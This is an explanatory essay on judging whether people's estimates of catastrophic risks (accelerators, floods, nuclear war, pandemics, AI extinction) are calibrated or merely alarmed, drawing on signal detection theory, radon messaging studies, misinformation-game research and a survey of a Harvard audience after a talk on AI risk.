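Doubt about an argument should raise a reported risk of 1 in a billion, because almost any other figure is higher. Likewise, it should lower a reported probability that is extremely close to 100%. When the reported risk is less extreme, a flaw in the argument could often just as well mean that the true risk is lower than reported.

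The chance of a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and journals don't retract every flawed paper. Flaws can come from the calculations, the model or the theory behind it. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on them. The designers of Castle Bravo, a 1954 nuclear test, predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactivity heats the planet.

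Particle accelerators are the main test case, because some people feared that one could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis put the chance that an American accelerator would create a dangerous form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one. Five years after the accelerator started running, Tegmark and Bostrom argued that the analysis had overlooked the bias in what survivors can observe. They recalculated the limit as 1 in a trillion. If Thomas is right about survivors, this correction may have been unnecessary, in which case Tegmark and Bostrom made the mistake.

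According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. The total risk can be that low only if the chance that the argument behind the figure is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, is also below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure of an argument.

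Adding separate arguments is a better way to reduce the doubt, as Mangano and Steven Giddings did in their published analysis. They argued that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If the black holes didn't evaporate, they would probably keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced harmful ones. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument independently had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three fail would be 1 in a million.

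### Scoring someone who doubts the report

Suppose a man who has read the 1-in-a-billion report says the chance is 1 in a million. His estimate is a thousand times too high if we judge it by the report, but right if we judge it by the corrected figure. He may have reached it through vague dread rather than by thinking about flawed arguments.

It would be convenient to use the corrected figure as the standard, but it depends almost entirely on how dangerous things are if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows. With the chance of a flaw still at 1 in 1,000, the total changes like this:

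| Risk if the argument is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |

The highest total is 50,000 times the lowest, even though the report is the same in each case. Ord and colleagues are right that we shouldn't take the report's figure at face value, but to correct it they use a guess in place of a calculation.

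The report is still useful as a lower limit, because someone who puts the risk far below 1 in a billion needs an even better argument than the report's. It can also help identify extreme alarm. To defend an estimate of 5%, someone would have to believe that the argument has roughly a 50% chance of being flawed and that, if it is, the chance of disaster is 10%. That would be a very strange opinion of a careful physics paper, but not of a rough model of nuclear war.

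### Better and worse ways to build an estimate

Beard and colleagues informally rated ten methods of estimating the chance of extreme disasters. Six of them are most relevant to the choice between models and opinions. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network can also represent how one cause changes the probability of another. "Toy models" are simple calculations, such as multiplying the chances of two events.

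| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Surveys of expert opinion | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |

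By these ratings, a survey of experts is more rigorous than a toy model, so a number from a formula isn't necessarily a better standard. Two papers used the same toy model to estimate the chance that influenza research would start a pandemic. They multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that the infection would escape, and their results differed by a factor of more than ten million.

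A modeller's worries about how people will react can also affect the estimate. Martin Hellman estimated the chance of nuclear war by multiplying the probabilities of four steps in a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Beard and colleagues say that he openly selected evidence to avoid seeming "alarmist". An estimate kept low for that reason is a poor standard for judging whether other people are too alarmed.

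Large scientific models can be weak on catastrophes. The models behind the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's reports aren't designed to predict the most extreme outcomes. When one produces such an outcome, scientists disagree about whether it is a warning or a failure of the model.

Baum noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were generally the hardest to use. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard and his co-authors agree that this trade-off exists but think the field could easily improve both quality and ease of use. For example, many researchers don't report how uncertain their estimates are, though doing so would take little effort.

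Baum also doubts that people always need the numbers. An action that reduces a risk and has no drawbacks is worth taking whatever the size of the risk, and according to GCRI's summary, decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from its result. The two influenza papers gave vastly different probabilities, but under their formula, fewer laboratory infections would mean less risk. A researcher could use even a weak model to test whether people understand such relationships, without scoring their probability estimates.

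### AI models and their expert inputs

Of the 66 sources in the review by Beard and colleagues, 45% relied at least partly on subjective opinion, including all the sources on AI. Researchers have since tried to build proper risk models for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to do this, and concludes that the field still has no agreed state of the art. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies calls for "state of the art" methods without defining the term.

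Since the 1970s, engineers have used fault trees to estimate the chance of nuclear reactor accidents. In doing so, they assume they can list most of the ways a system might fail. That assumption is reasonable for a reactor, which has known parts and a limited job, but AI systems have general abilities, and people use them in settings that nobody has identified in advance.

Bayesian networks are one of the two approaches that Jackson and colleagues compare. They suit events such as a cyberattack, where each stage can succeed only if the earlier ones have. Modellers can update the networks with test results and reports of real incidents, but much of the information has to come from experts, and it is hard to get well-calibrated probabilities from them.

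Suppose an AI catastrophe requires four steps. One group of experts gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and another group gives each a 20% chance. The same model produces 6.25% for the first group and 0.16% for the second, a 39-fold difference. Breaking the danger into steps may help the groups find where they disagree, but it doesn't show who is right.

A model that takes its probabilities from experts isn't a standard independent of them. If Omar raises his estimate of extinction from AI to 3%, and this matches both the experts' median and a model that uses those experts' probabilities, the two matches count as one test of his estimate.

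*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) reasonably objects that AI differs from ordinary engineering only in degree. The engineers who warned NASA before the *Challenger* disaster had no large statistical trials either, and risk managers often have to use imprecise and disputed expert judgments. But a researcher scoring a layperson's answers can leave an answer unscored, whereas someone who must decide whether to launch a shuttle can't wait for better numbers.

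### Which hazards can a model score?

*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) distinguishes randomness, lack of knowledge and ignorance. Randomness, such as in the timing of storms, remains even if we understand a system completely. Lack of knowledge can shrink as we collect data. Under ignorance, nobody can give even a plausible range, because the relevant outcomes or mechanisms are unknown. A model can be an excellent standard when the uncertainty is mostly randomness, but not when it is mostly ignorance.

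Ord and colleagues suggest some practical checks. Researchers can test a model against smaller and more common disasters, ask other teams to repeat the calculations, and see whether different theories give the same answer. These checks, together with the size of the disagreements so far, suggest the following order, from the most trustworthy standard to the least:

| Hazard | Quality of the model | What it can score |
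|---|---|---|
| Floods | Detailed simulations, though a model and an official map can differ eightfold | Differences between homes, and errors of more than about tenfold |
| Asteroid impacts | Well-understood physics, with published figures 10 to 20 times apart | Errors of more than about a hundredfold in the chance of an impact |
| Particle accelerators | Strong physics, but the tiny probabilities depend on the argument being sound | Extreme alarm, and estimates below the report's figure |
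| Natural pandemics and climate change | Large models, with much less certainty about the extremes | Estimates of moderately severe outcomes |
| Nuclear war | Chains of steps, with few data and some inputs that the modeller chose | Near-certainty in either direction |
| Pandemics from laboratory research | The same simple model has given results over ten million times apart | Understanding of the causes, but not the probability |
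| Human extinction caused by AI | No agreed model, and many inputs from experts | Nothing independently of the experts |

The cut-offs are rough, but they follow the rule that a researcher should count an answer as wrong only if it is further from the model than competent models are from each other. The homeowner's answer of 1% would be acceptable because it lies between the map and the model, but a 1% estimate for a large asteroid impact by 2100 would count as wrong.

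The hazards with the best models are mostly not the ones that experts consider most likely to end humanity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both domain experts and superforecasters attributed more extinction risk to AI than to nuclear war, yet AI is last in this table. Part of the reason for this mismatch is that our species has already survived natural hazards with long records many times. When researchers test how a lecture about AI changes its audience's risk estimates, they can use floods and other well-modelled hazards as controls, but they can't use a model of AI risk to decide whether the audience's new estimates of extinction are too high.

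## How can better calibrated be told apart from more alarmed?

To tell whether a lecture taught people something or only frightened them, we need to ask them about several dangers of different sizes, not just one. Frightened people tend to give higher answers for all of them, while people whose judgment has improved should raise the answers that were too low and lower the ones that were too high.

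### Level and slope

Suppose Clara estimates the yearly chance of three hazards whose benchmarks are 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. In powers of ten, these are −2, −4 and −6. The table gives her answers in the same units, before any lecture and after either of two lectures:

| | Largest hazard | Middle hazard | Smallest hazard | Slope | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | −2 | −4 | −6 | 1 | −4 |
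| Before any lecture | −2.5 | −3 | −3.5 | 0.25 | −3 |
| After an alarming lecture | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 | 0.25 | −2 |
| After a calibrating lecture | −2.2 | −3.8 | −5.4 | 0.8 | −3.8 |

The level is the average of her three answers. The slope is how much her answers rise when the benchmark rises by one power of ten. At first, she thinks the largest hazard is ten times as likely as the smallest, when it is really 10,000 times as likely. Her answers rise by one power of ten while the benchmarks rise by four, so her slope is 0.25.

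The alarming lecture multiplies all her estimates by ten and leaves the slope unchanged. The calibrating lecture roughly doubles her estimate for the largest hazard, from 0.32% to 0.63%, but divides her estimate for the smallest by about 80.

Both lectures raise her answer for the largest hazard, so a researcher who asked only about that hazard would see more concern after either lecture. He would also think the alarming lecture did no harm, because her answer would go from about three times too low to about three times too high, leaving the error about the same size.

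The average squared error, measured in powers of ten, separates the two kinds of mistake:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(y_i-x_i)^2=\underbrace{(\bar y-\bar x)^2}_{\text{level}}+\underbrace{(b-1)^2 s_x^2}_{\text{slope}}+\text{scatter}$$

Here *x* is a benchmark, *y* is Clara's answer, the bars mark averages, *b* is her slope and *s*ₓ² is the variance of the benchmarks. Scatter is the error from answers that don't lie on a straight line, which is zero in this example. Before the lecture, Clara's error is 1 for level plus 1.5 for slope, or 2.5. The alarming lecture raises the level part to 4 and leaves the slope part at 1.5. The calibrating lecture reduces the total to about 0.15.

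People's estimates of ordinary dangers look rather like Clara's first answers. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died in a year from each of 41 causes. The estimates rose with the official figures, but much too slowly. People overestimated rare causes such as botulism and tornadoes, and underestimated common ones such as strokes and diabetes.

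The same experiment showed how easily the overall level of people's estimates can shift on its own. Some people first learned that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor vehicle accidents, and others that about 1,000 died from electrocution. The first group gave higher estimates for most of the other causes of death, but both groups ranked the causes in much the same order.

When the slope of concern against actual risk is too low, the public can worry too much about some dangers and too little about others. A critic can then make the same people look complacent by asking about strokes or hysterical by asking about tornadoes.

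### Sensitivity and response bias

Psychologists face a similar problem in memory experiments. A witness who says "yes, I have seen him before" to every photograph will be right about everyone she has met, even if she remembers none of them. Signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s, separates sensitivity, another name for discrimination, from response bias, which is how readily a person gives one answer rather than the other.

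Suppose Clara goes through a list of 100 hazards, 50 of which are serious by some agreed definition, and says which ones she thinks are serious:

| | Serious hazards she calls serious | Minor hazards she calls serious | Correct answers | Sensitivity (*d*′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any lecture | 84% | 16% | 84% | 2.0 |
| After an alarming lecture | 98% | 50% | 74% | 2.1 |
| After an instructive lecture | 94% | 6% | 94% | 3.1 |

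The usual measure of sensitivity is

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of serious hazards she calls serious, *F* is the share of minor ones she calls serious, and *z* converts each share to standard deviations on a normal curve. The alarming lecture hardly changes her sensitivity. It makes her call more things serious, whether they are or not. But if the researcher had tested her only on serious hazards, the alarming lecture would have looked better than the instructive one, with a score of 98% against 94%.

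Response bias corresponds closely to level. Sensitivity corresponds less closely to slope, because it also depends on how much a person's answers vary at random. Clara's first three answers had a slope of only 0.25, but they put the hazards in the right order. If her answers vary around her line with a standard deviation of *s*, the chance that she ranks two hazards correctly is

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{b\,\Delta}{s\sqrt2}\right)$$

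where Δ is the distance between their benchmarks in powers of ten and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a slope of 0.25 and a scatter of half a power of ten, she would rank two hazards that are a hundredfold apart correctly 76% of the time. Raising the slope to 0.8 would increase this to 99%. But if she only spread her answers more widely, so that slope and scatter both doubled, she would still be right 76% of the time.

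How people use a rating scale can mislead researchers who compare average ratings. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2024), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled people rating true and false news items from 1 to 7. They changed how the raters used the scale but not the raters' ability to tell true items from false ones. The average ratings of true and false items differed by 1.0 when the raters used all seven points and by 2.2 when they mostly chose 1 or 7.

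Higham and colleagues recommend a measure called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discrimination. The measure barely changed when the raters used the scale differently.

A lecture could steepen people's slopes just by getting them used to writing very small numbers. For probabilities this is a gain, because "1 in a million" has a definite meaning, unlike a rating of 6 out of 7. But someone who used to write 1% for everything unlikely may now be closer to the benchmarks without knowing which dangers are greater. Researchers should report both the slope and the share of pairs of dangers that people rank correctly.

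### Seven criteria for a message about risk

*Some Criteria for Evaluating Risk Messages* (Weinstein and Sandman, 1993) proposes seven criteria for judging explanations of everyday hazards and illustrates them with a test of ways to explain radon, a radioactive gas that can cause lung cancer. The last column of the table applies each criterion to a message that merely frightens everyone equally.

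| Criterion | Question | Can a merely alarming message pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Do people understand the message? | Yes |
| Agreement | Do they accept its recommendation or interpretation? | Yes |
| Dose-response consistency | Do people with more exposure to a hazard see more risk, or show more readiness to act, than people with less? | Only if they did so already |
| Hazard-response consistency | Do people who face a riskier hazard see more risk, or show more readiness to act, than people who face a safer one? | Only if they did so already |
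| Uniformity | Do people with the same level of risk respond alike? | Yes |
| Audience evaluation | Do people find the message helpful, accurate and clear? | Yes |
| Types of failure | When the message fails, does it mostly fail in the more acceptable way? | Yes, if overreaction is more acceptable |

Comprehension, agreement and audience ratings don't show that concern has become more accurate, because a false message can be clear, convincing and popular. These measures may be tempting because organisers can collect them with a short questionnaire at the door. Comprehension isn't even a good guide to action, since people's knowledge about radon has almost no correlation with whether they test their homes for it.

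Dose-response and hazard-response consistency both measure slope, which is how much concern rises with risk. Uniformity measures how little answers vary among people who face the same risk. Uniformity alone doesn't show calibration, since people in a town where everyone is terrified would also answer alike. Combined with a steep slope, it means that people can tell greater risks from smaller ones.

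Radon is convenient for studying dose-response consistency because its level varies between homes and a cheap test can measure it. The radon researchers asked people to imagine a particular test result, gave them all the same fact sheet, and explained the size of the risk in different ways. People saw more risk when their imagined result was higher. Three things improved the explanations: a recommended level for taking action, specific advice for different levels, and a "risk ladder", a chart with low test results at the bottom and high ones at the top.

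The ladder can also distort judgments. In *High Risk or Low* (1994), Sandman, Weinstein and Miller asked New Jersey homeowners to assume a certain level of radon or asbestos in their homes, and found that the level's position on the ladder affected how risky it seemed. A designer could therefore raise everyone's concern by cutting off the top of the ladder, so that each result appears higher up, or increase the difference in concern between two results by drawing them further apart. To find out whether people have learned about radon or only reacted to a picture, a researcher should ask them again later without the ladder.

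Researchers need to look at each level of exposure separately, as a map experiment in Ireland shows. Some people saw a map that classed areas as having high or low radon risk, and others saw one with an added "moderate" class. The extra class raised perceived risk among people in moderate-risk areas and left it unchanged among people in high-risk areas. A researcher who surveyed only the moderate-risk areas might have concluded that the new map was alarmist, and one who surveyed only the high-risk areas might have thought it useless.

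People's responses to hazards are often out of proportion to the risk. In 1987, experts ranked indoor radon at the top of 31 environmental problems, tied with workers' exposure to chemicals. In opinion polls, the public put radon at or near the bottom of 25 problems and hazardous waste sites at the top. When officials planned to move soil containing low-level radioactive waste, which state experts considered an insignificant threat, angry citizens threatened civil disobedience and stopped the move. Yet *Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) found that apathy was the most common response to radon in New Jersey, based on questionnaires from 141 residents who were potentially at risk or had already responded to information about radon, and a statewide survey of 800.

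If most people are apathetic about a real danger, a message that makes them more worried may be an improvement. But if researchers measure only worry about radon, a rise would look the same whether people had understood radon or had become more frightened of everything radioactive, including the soil.

When people compare different hazards, rather than different doses of one hazard, their concern can also differ for reasons other than probability. Radon is natural, while officials wanted to impose the soil on people. Residents might have agreed with the experts about the probability of cancer and still objected to how officials had treated them. Researchers should therefore ask about probability separately from worry and readiness to act, because a low slope is clearly a mistake only for the probability estimates.

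### Discernment or distrust?

Psychologists who study misinformation have argued for several years about whether their training helps people tell real news from fake or only shifts how they rate all news. Much of the argument concerns Bad News, an online game in which players pose as fake-news producers and gain followers by using tricks such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. A related game, Go Viral!, does the same for false claims about COVID-19. Both games are based on inoculation, the idea that practice with a weak dose of manipulation will help people recognise it later.

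In early studies, people rated news items before and after playing a game, and researchers reported that players had become better at spotting false ones. But some of the researchers left the ratings of true items out of their main analysis or didn't report them. Without those ratings, we can't tell whether players became better at telling false items from true ones or just more suspicious of all news. A test of someone's concern about catastrophes has the same problem if it includes only serious hazards.

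Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five papers with 17,867 participants. Eight groups had played one of the games, and five comparison groups had played Tetris or nothing. The table gives the average changes between the tests, in standard deviations:

| | Inoculation games | Comparison groups | Difference |
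|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.08 (*p* = 0.61) |
| Tendency to answer "false" | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.41 (*p* = 0.01) |

The players had become more suspicious of news in general. Their discrimination, or ability to tell true news from false, improved slightly, but not significantly more than that of people who had played Tetris. This is good evidence of a change in response bias, but weaker evidence that the games don't improve discrimination. The reported statistics are compatible with a difference in discrimination from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the paper's title is too strong.

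One study in this reanalysis shows why a comparison group would be useful in research on concern about catastrophes. People who played Go Viral! discriminated better a week after the game than before it, but so did people who played Tetris, apparently because the later test used new items that were easier. Without the Tetris group, the improvement would have looked like an effect of Go Viral!.

In most of the studies, false items also heavily outnumbered true ones, so people may have noticed during the test that "false" was usually the right answer. Similarly, if a researcher asks only about hazards that the public underestimates, anyone who learns to guess high will seem to have improved.

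Modirrousta-Galian and Higham also explain why the reason for a change in bias is hard to identify. A player may see a news item exactly as she did before but demand more evidence before calling it reliable, or she may now see signs of manipulation everywhere, including in honest articles that use emotional language. Her ratings would be the same in both cases. Likewise, someone who gives higher probabilities after a lecture on nuclear war may now believe the world is more dangerous, or may be using higher numbers to express the same belief.

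Defenders of inoculation have replied with a larger analysis, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026), which reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. It found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the 2023 paper.

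However, another analysis, of individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants, found that inoculation made people stricter without making them better at telling true from false. In four coordinated replications of an earlier experiment with the game Bad News, playing it reduced belief in true tweets about as much as in false ones.

These analyses cover different sets of experiments and interventions, which may explain part of the disagreement. Both sides also have some stake in the outcome, since Sander van der Linden, a co-author of the favourable analysis, ran the first large Bad News study, and Higham has published several critiques. The dispute isn't settled, but both sides now accept that a successful intervention has to improve discrimination between true and false news, not just lower trust in false news.

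Games that teach people to spot misinformation may need to give players feedback. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues made players better at telling misinformation from reliable information by adding exercises with feedback. People could get similar feedback on their estimates of how many people die from strokes or floods, but not on their estimates of the probability of human extinction.

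### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people went to a public event at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI could kill everyone. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

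In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience, before and after the evening's event, how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, assuming that companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from "under 5%" to "above 95%". Of the 129 who answered beforehand, 89 also answered afterwards.

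The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 chose a higher range, 6 chose a lower one and 54 didn't change. Average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The share who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, but there was little room for it to rise.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the changes in the risk estimates are 3,734 times as likely if rises and falls occur in the observed proportions as they are if both are equally common. This is strong evidence that the estimates went up, but it is not evidence that the increases were justified.

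The survey covered only one hazard, so its results can't distinguish a change in level from a change in slope. Clara's estimate for the largest hazard rose after both lectures, and either kind of change could explain the Harvard audience's answers. Two more questions, perhaps about asteroids and pandemics, would have shown whether people had become more worried about AI in particular or about disasters in general.

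Under both the Brier and the logarithmic scores, raising an estimate from 50% to 70% is an improvement only if the benchmark is above about 60%. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, their median answer was 5%, but they weren't asked to assume that development would go largely unimpeded. Someone who thinks governments will probably intervene could answer 5% without that assumption and 60% with it, and not contradict themselves.

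Kestin and Soares interpret the results as "belief updating", partly because people who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But greater confidence isn't a reliable sign that someone has learned something, because fear as well as good evidence can make people more confident, and learning more about a disputed subject can make a careful person less sure.

The differences within the audience are more informative. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject before:

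| Previous familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

After the event, people who knew less about the subject tended to give higher estimates than people who knew more. The natural explanation is that newcomers had the most to learn, while the others had already heard the arguments. But if those arguments had persuaded the more knowledgeable people, they should have arrived with higher estimates, and they showed no significant sign of this. Perhaps they had also heard good replies to Soares, or perhaps people who attend such events are unusual in other ways. Only two of the ten experts changed their answers, which is too few to support much of a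 conclusion.

The study had no control group, so some of the rise could be due to answering the same question twice. The survey was anonymous, but Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may still have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just applauded. Forty people answered only the first survey, and those who found the talk unconvincing may have been more likely to leave early. If none of the 40 raised their estimates, the share of people who raised theirs falls from 33% to 22%. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later.

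The answer choices were also too coarse to detect some improvements, since the lowest was "under 5%". Soares was assessing his own talk, though he and Kestin openly describe most of these weaknesses. The study is a reasonable first step. It shows that the event probably raised the AI risk estimates people gave that evening, but it can't show that anyone's judgment improved.

### A trial that could tell the difference

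A better study would test an intervention on several hazards at once. Suppose researchers want to evaluate a two-hour course on judging rare dangers, which covers strokes, tornadoes and nuclear war. They would first run a pilot survey to find which hazards people underestimate and which they overestimate. The pilot should use different people from the main study, because if the researchers picked out each participant's own lowest answers, those answers would tend to rise the next time by chance.

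They would then divide about 1,200 new people at random into three groups:

- One group takes the course with evidence that nuclear war is more likely than many people think, such as the history of false alarms in warning systems.
- Another takes the same course with evidence that nuclear war is less likely, such as the safeguards that governments have added since.
- A control group takes a course of the same length on an unrelated subject.

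All the evidence should be true, and the two versions should be equally long and vivid. After the trial, everyone should receive the evidence they missed.

The researchers should also ask about a control hazard, such as death from lightning, that the course never mentions and gives people no reason to reassess. An accident at a nuclear power station would be a poor control for a course about nuclear war, because people could sensibly connect the two.

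Before the trial, the researchers would publish the changes they expect, relative to the control group:

| | If judgment improves | If people become more alarmed | If people become more dismissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strokes (people underestimate them) | Up | Up | Down |
| Tornadoes (people overestimate them) | Down | Up | Down |
| Lightning (not in the course) | No change | Up | Down |
| Nuclear war, with evidence for a higher risk | Up | Up | Down |
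| Nuclear war, with evidence for a lower risk | Down | Up | Down |

Most studies of a frightening lecture measure something like the fourth row, where better calibration and greater alarm would produce the same result. The second, third and fifth rows can distinguish the two. Without a prediction published beforehand, a researcher could explain almost any result. If fear of tornadoes rose, for example, he could say the course had made people appropriately cautious.

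The changes can also give two simple scores. Let Δ*U* be the average change for hazards that people underestimate and Δ*O* the average change for those they overestimate, both in powers of ten and after subtracting the change in the control group:

$$\text{correction}=\frac{\Delta U-\Delta O}{2}\qquad\text{alarm}=\frac{\Delta U+\Delta O}{2}$$

If estimates for strokes rise by 0.5 and estimates for tornadoes fall by 0.7, the correction is 0.6 and the alarm is −0.1. If both rise by 0.5, the correction is 0 and the alarm is 0.5. The correction score would also rise if people overcorrected and underestimated tornadoes, so the researchers should check that the average distance from the benchmarks has fallen.

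The same calculation works without a benchmark for the two versions of the evidence about nuclear war. Suppose estimates rise by 0.6 after the evidence for a higher risk and by 0.4 after the evidence for a lower risk. Half the difference between these rises, 0.1, measures how far people followed the evidence. The average rise is 0.5, so most of the effect came from spending two hours on a frightening subject.

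The trial needs several other precautions:

- **Formats.** Half the people in each group should answer in percentages first and as "1 in X" later, and the others in the reverse order. An improvement that appears in only one format may be a habit of using certain numbers, given how much answers about extinction can differ between formats.
- **Questions.** The researchers should prepare two sets of equally difficult questions and decide at random which set each person answers first. This prevents the mistake in the Go Viral! study, where the later questions seem to have been easier.
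- **Worry and readiness to act.** People should rate their worry and divide a sum of money among charities that deal with the different hazards and are equally effective per unit of risk.
- **Delay.** A second test about three months later would show whether the changes last. In one of the Bad News studies, the extra suspicion had disappeared after nine weeks, except among people who had taken repeated tests. Half the participants should therefore skip the test immediately after the course, so that the researchers can separate the effect of the course from the effect of being reminded.
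- **Margins.** The researchers should say beforehand how small a change for lightning counts as no change. A result that isn't statistically significant may only mean that the trial was too small.

How many people the trial needs depends on how much their answers vary. If changes differ from person to person by about one power of ten, 400 people per group would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 powers of ten between two groups. Harvard's 89 people would have been too few for three groups, even with the other precautions.

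A lecture on a single danger needs a slightly different test. No one should expect a talk about AI to improve people's estimates of strokes and tornadoes, so a flat slope across those hazards wouldn't count against the talk. The hazards with benchmarks would all serve as controls, and the researchers would rely mainly on the two versions of the evidence.

### Where a benchmark is still missing

Such a trial could show that people had learned to use evidence about nuclear war, but not how likely they should think it is. Suppose one person begins at 1% and another at 50%, and both learn something that would be three times as likely if a war were coming as it would be otherwise. By the rules of probability, both should triple their odds, which takes the first to about 3% and the second to 75%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but their estimates still differ by a factor of about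 25.

In practice, nobody knows that a piece of evidence about nuclear war is exactly three times as likely in one case as in the other, so the researchers can predict which way people's estimates should move, but not how far. Someone who goes from 1% to 1.1% and someone who goes from 1% to 40% have both moved in the predicted direction.

People can disagree even about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower an estimate. If officers recognised a false alarm in time, one person may see this as proof that the world came close to war, and another as proof that the safeguards work. Researchers who expect the story to raise estimates would record a failure if a participant lowered hers, although she may have thought more carefully than they did. They could ask specialists with opposing views to agree on the direction beforehand, and discard any evidence on which the specialists can't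 agree. This would make the trial fairer, but it might also remove the most important evidence.

The trial tests only how well people use the evidence they receive, not whether the lecturer chose it fairly. Even people who update perfectly will end up with a poor estimate if they hear ten good arguments for one side and none for the other.

Better estimates of strokes and tornadoes don't guarantee better estimates of nuclear war. The course may have taught a general skill, such as thinking in powers of ten, or just two facts about American deaths. Testing people on familiar hazards that the course didn't cover would help show which. If they also improved on those, improvement on nuclear war would be more plausible, but we would still be assuming that what works for hazards with thousands of recorded deaths carries over to one with almost no record.

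Two courses could therefore pass every part of the trial (steeper slopes, no effect on the control hazard, and sensible responses to evidence in both directions) and still leave one audience with a median estimate for nuclear war of 1% and the other with 10%. The trial would give no reason to prefer either figure.

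## When the stakes are extreme, is more alarm sometimes the right result?

Worrying too much about nuclear war seems a much smaller mistake than worrying too little, so many people would prefer a lecture that leaves its audience with an estimate of 10% to one that leaves them with 1%. This difference between the two mistakes may be a good reason to take precautions even if the probability is low, but it isn't a reason to believe the probability is high.

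### Acting on a small probability

Suppose a government's advisers put the chance of a very severe pandemic in the next ten years at 1%. The government could buy a stockpile of masks and drugs for $20 billion, build spare hospitals for $200 billion, or do both. Each precaution would reduce the losses from such a pandemic by $3 trillion. If the government cares only about average losses, a precaution is worth its cost when the probability is above

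$$p^*=\frac{C}{B}$$

where *C* is the cost of the precaution and *B* is the loss it would prevent if the pandemic came.

| Precaution | Cost | Loss prevented in a pandemic | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | $20 billion | $3 trillion | 0.67% |
| Spare hospitals | $200 billion | $3 trillion | 6.7% |

With a 1% chance of a pandemic, each precaution prevents an average loss of $30 billion. The stockpile is therefore worth buying, even though there is a 99% chance that nobody will need it. The advisers didn't have to exaggerate the risk to justify it. If they had put the chance at 10% to secure the stockpile, the government might also have built the hospitals, spending $200 billion to prevent an average loss of $30 billion.

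A government can also become more cautious without changing its probability estimate. If it thinks that a dollar lost in a disaster matters three times as much as a dollar spent in normal times, the two thresholds fall to 0.22% and 2.2%. That weighting is a value judgment that citizens can debate openly. Officials who instead tripled the probability would make the same decisions, but they would be presenting a value judgment as a fact.

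### Ruin and fat tails

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) argues that weighing expected harm against benefit fails when the risk is ruin, a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction. Because the harm would last forever, the paper treats it as effectively infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite harm, is also infinite, so no finite benefit can justify the risk. Anyone proposing something that might cause ruin would have to show with near-certainty that it is safe. Taleb and his colleagues would apply this rule to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, because they think its possible harm is more limited.

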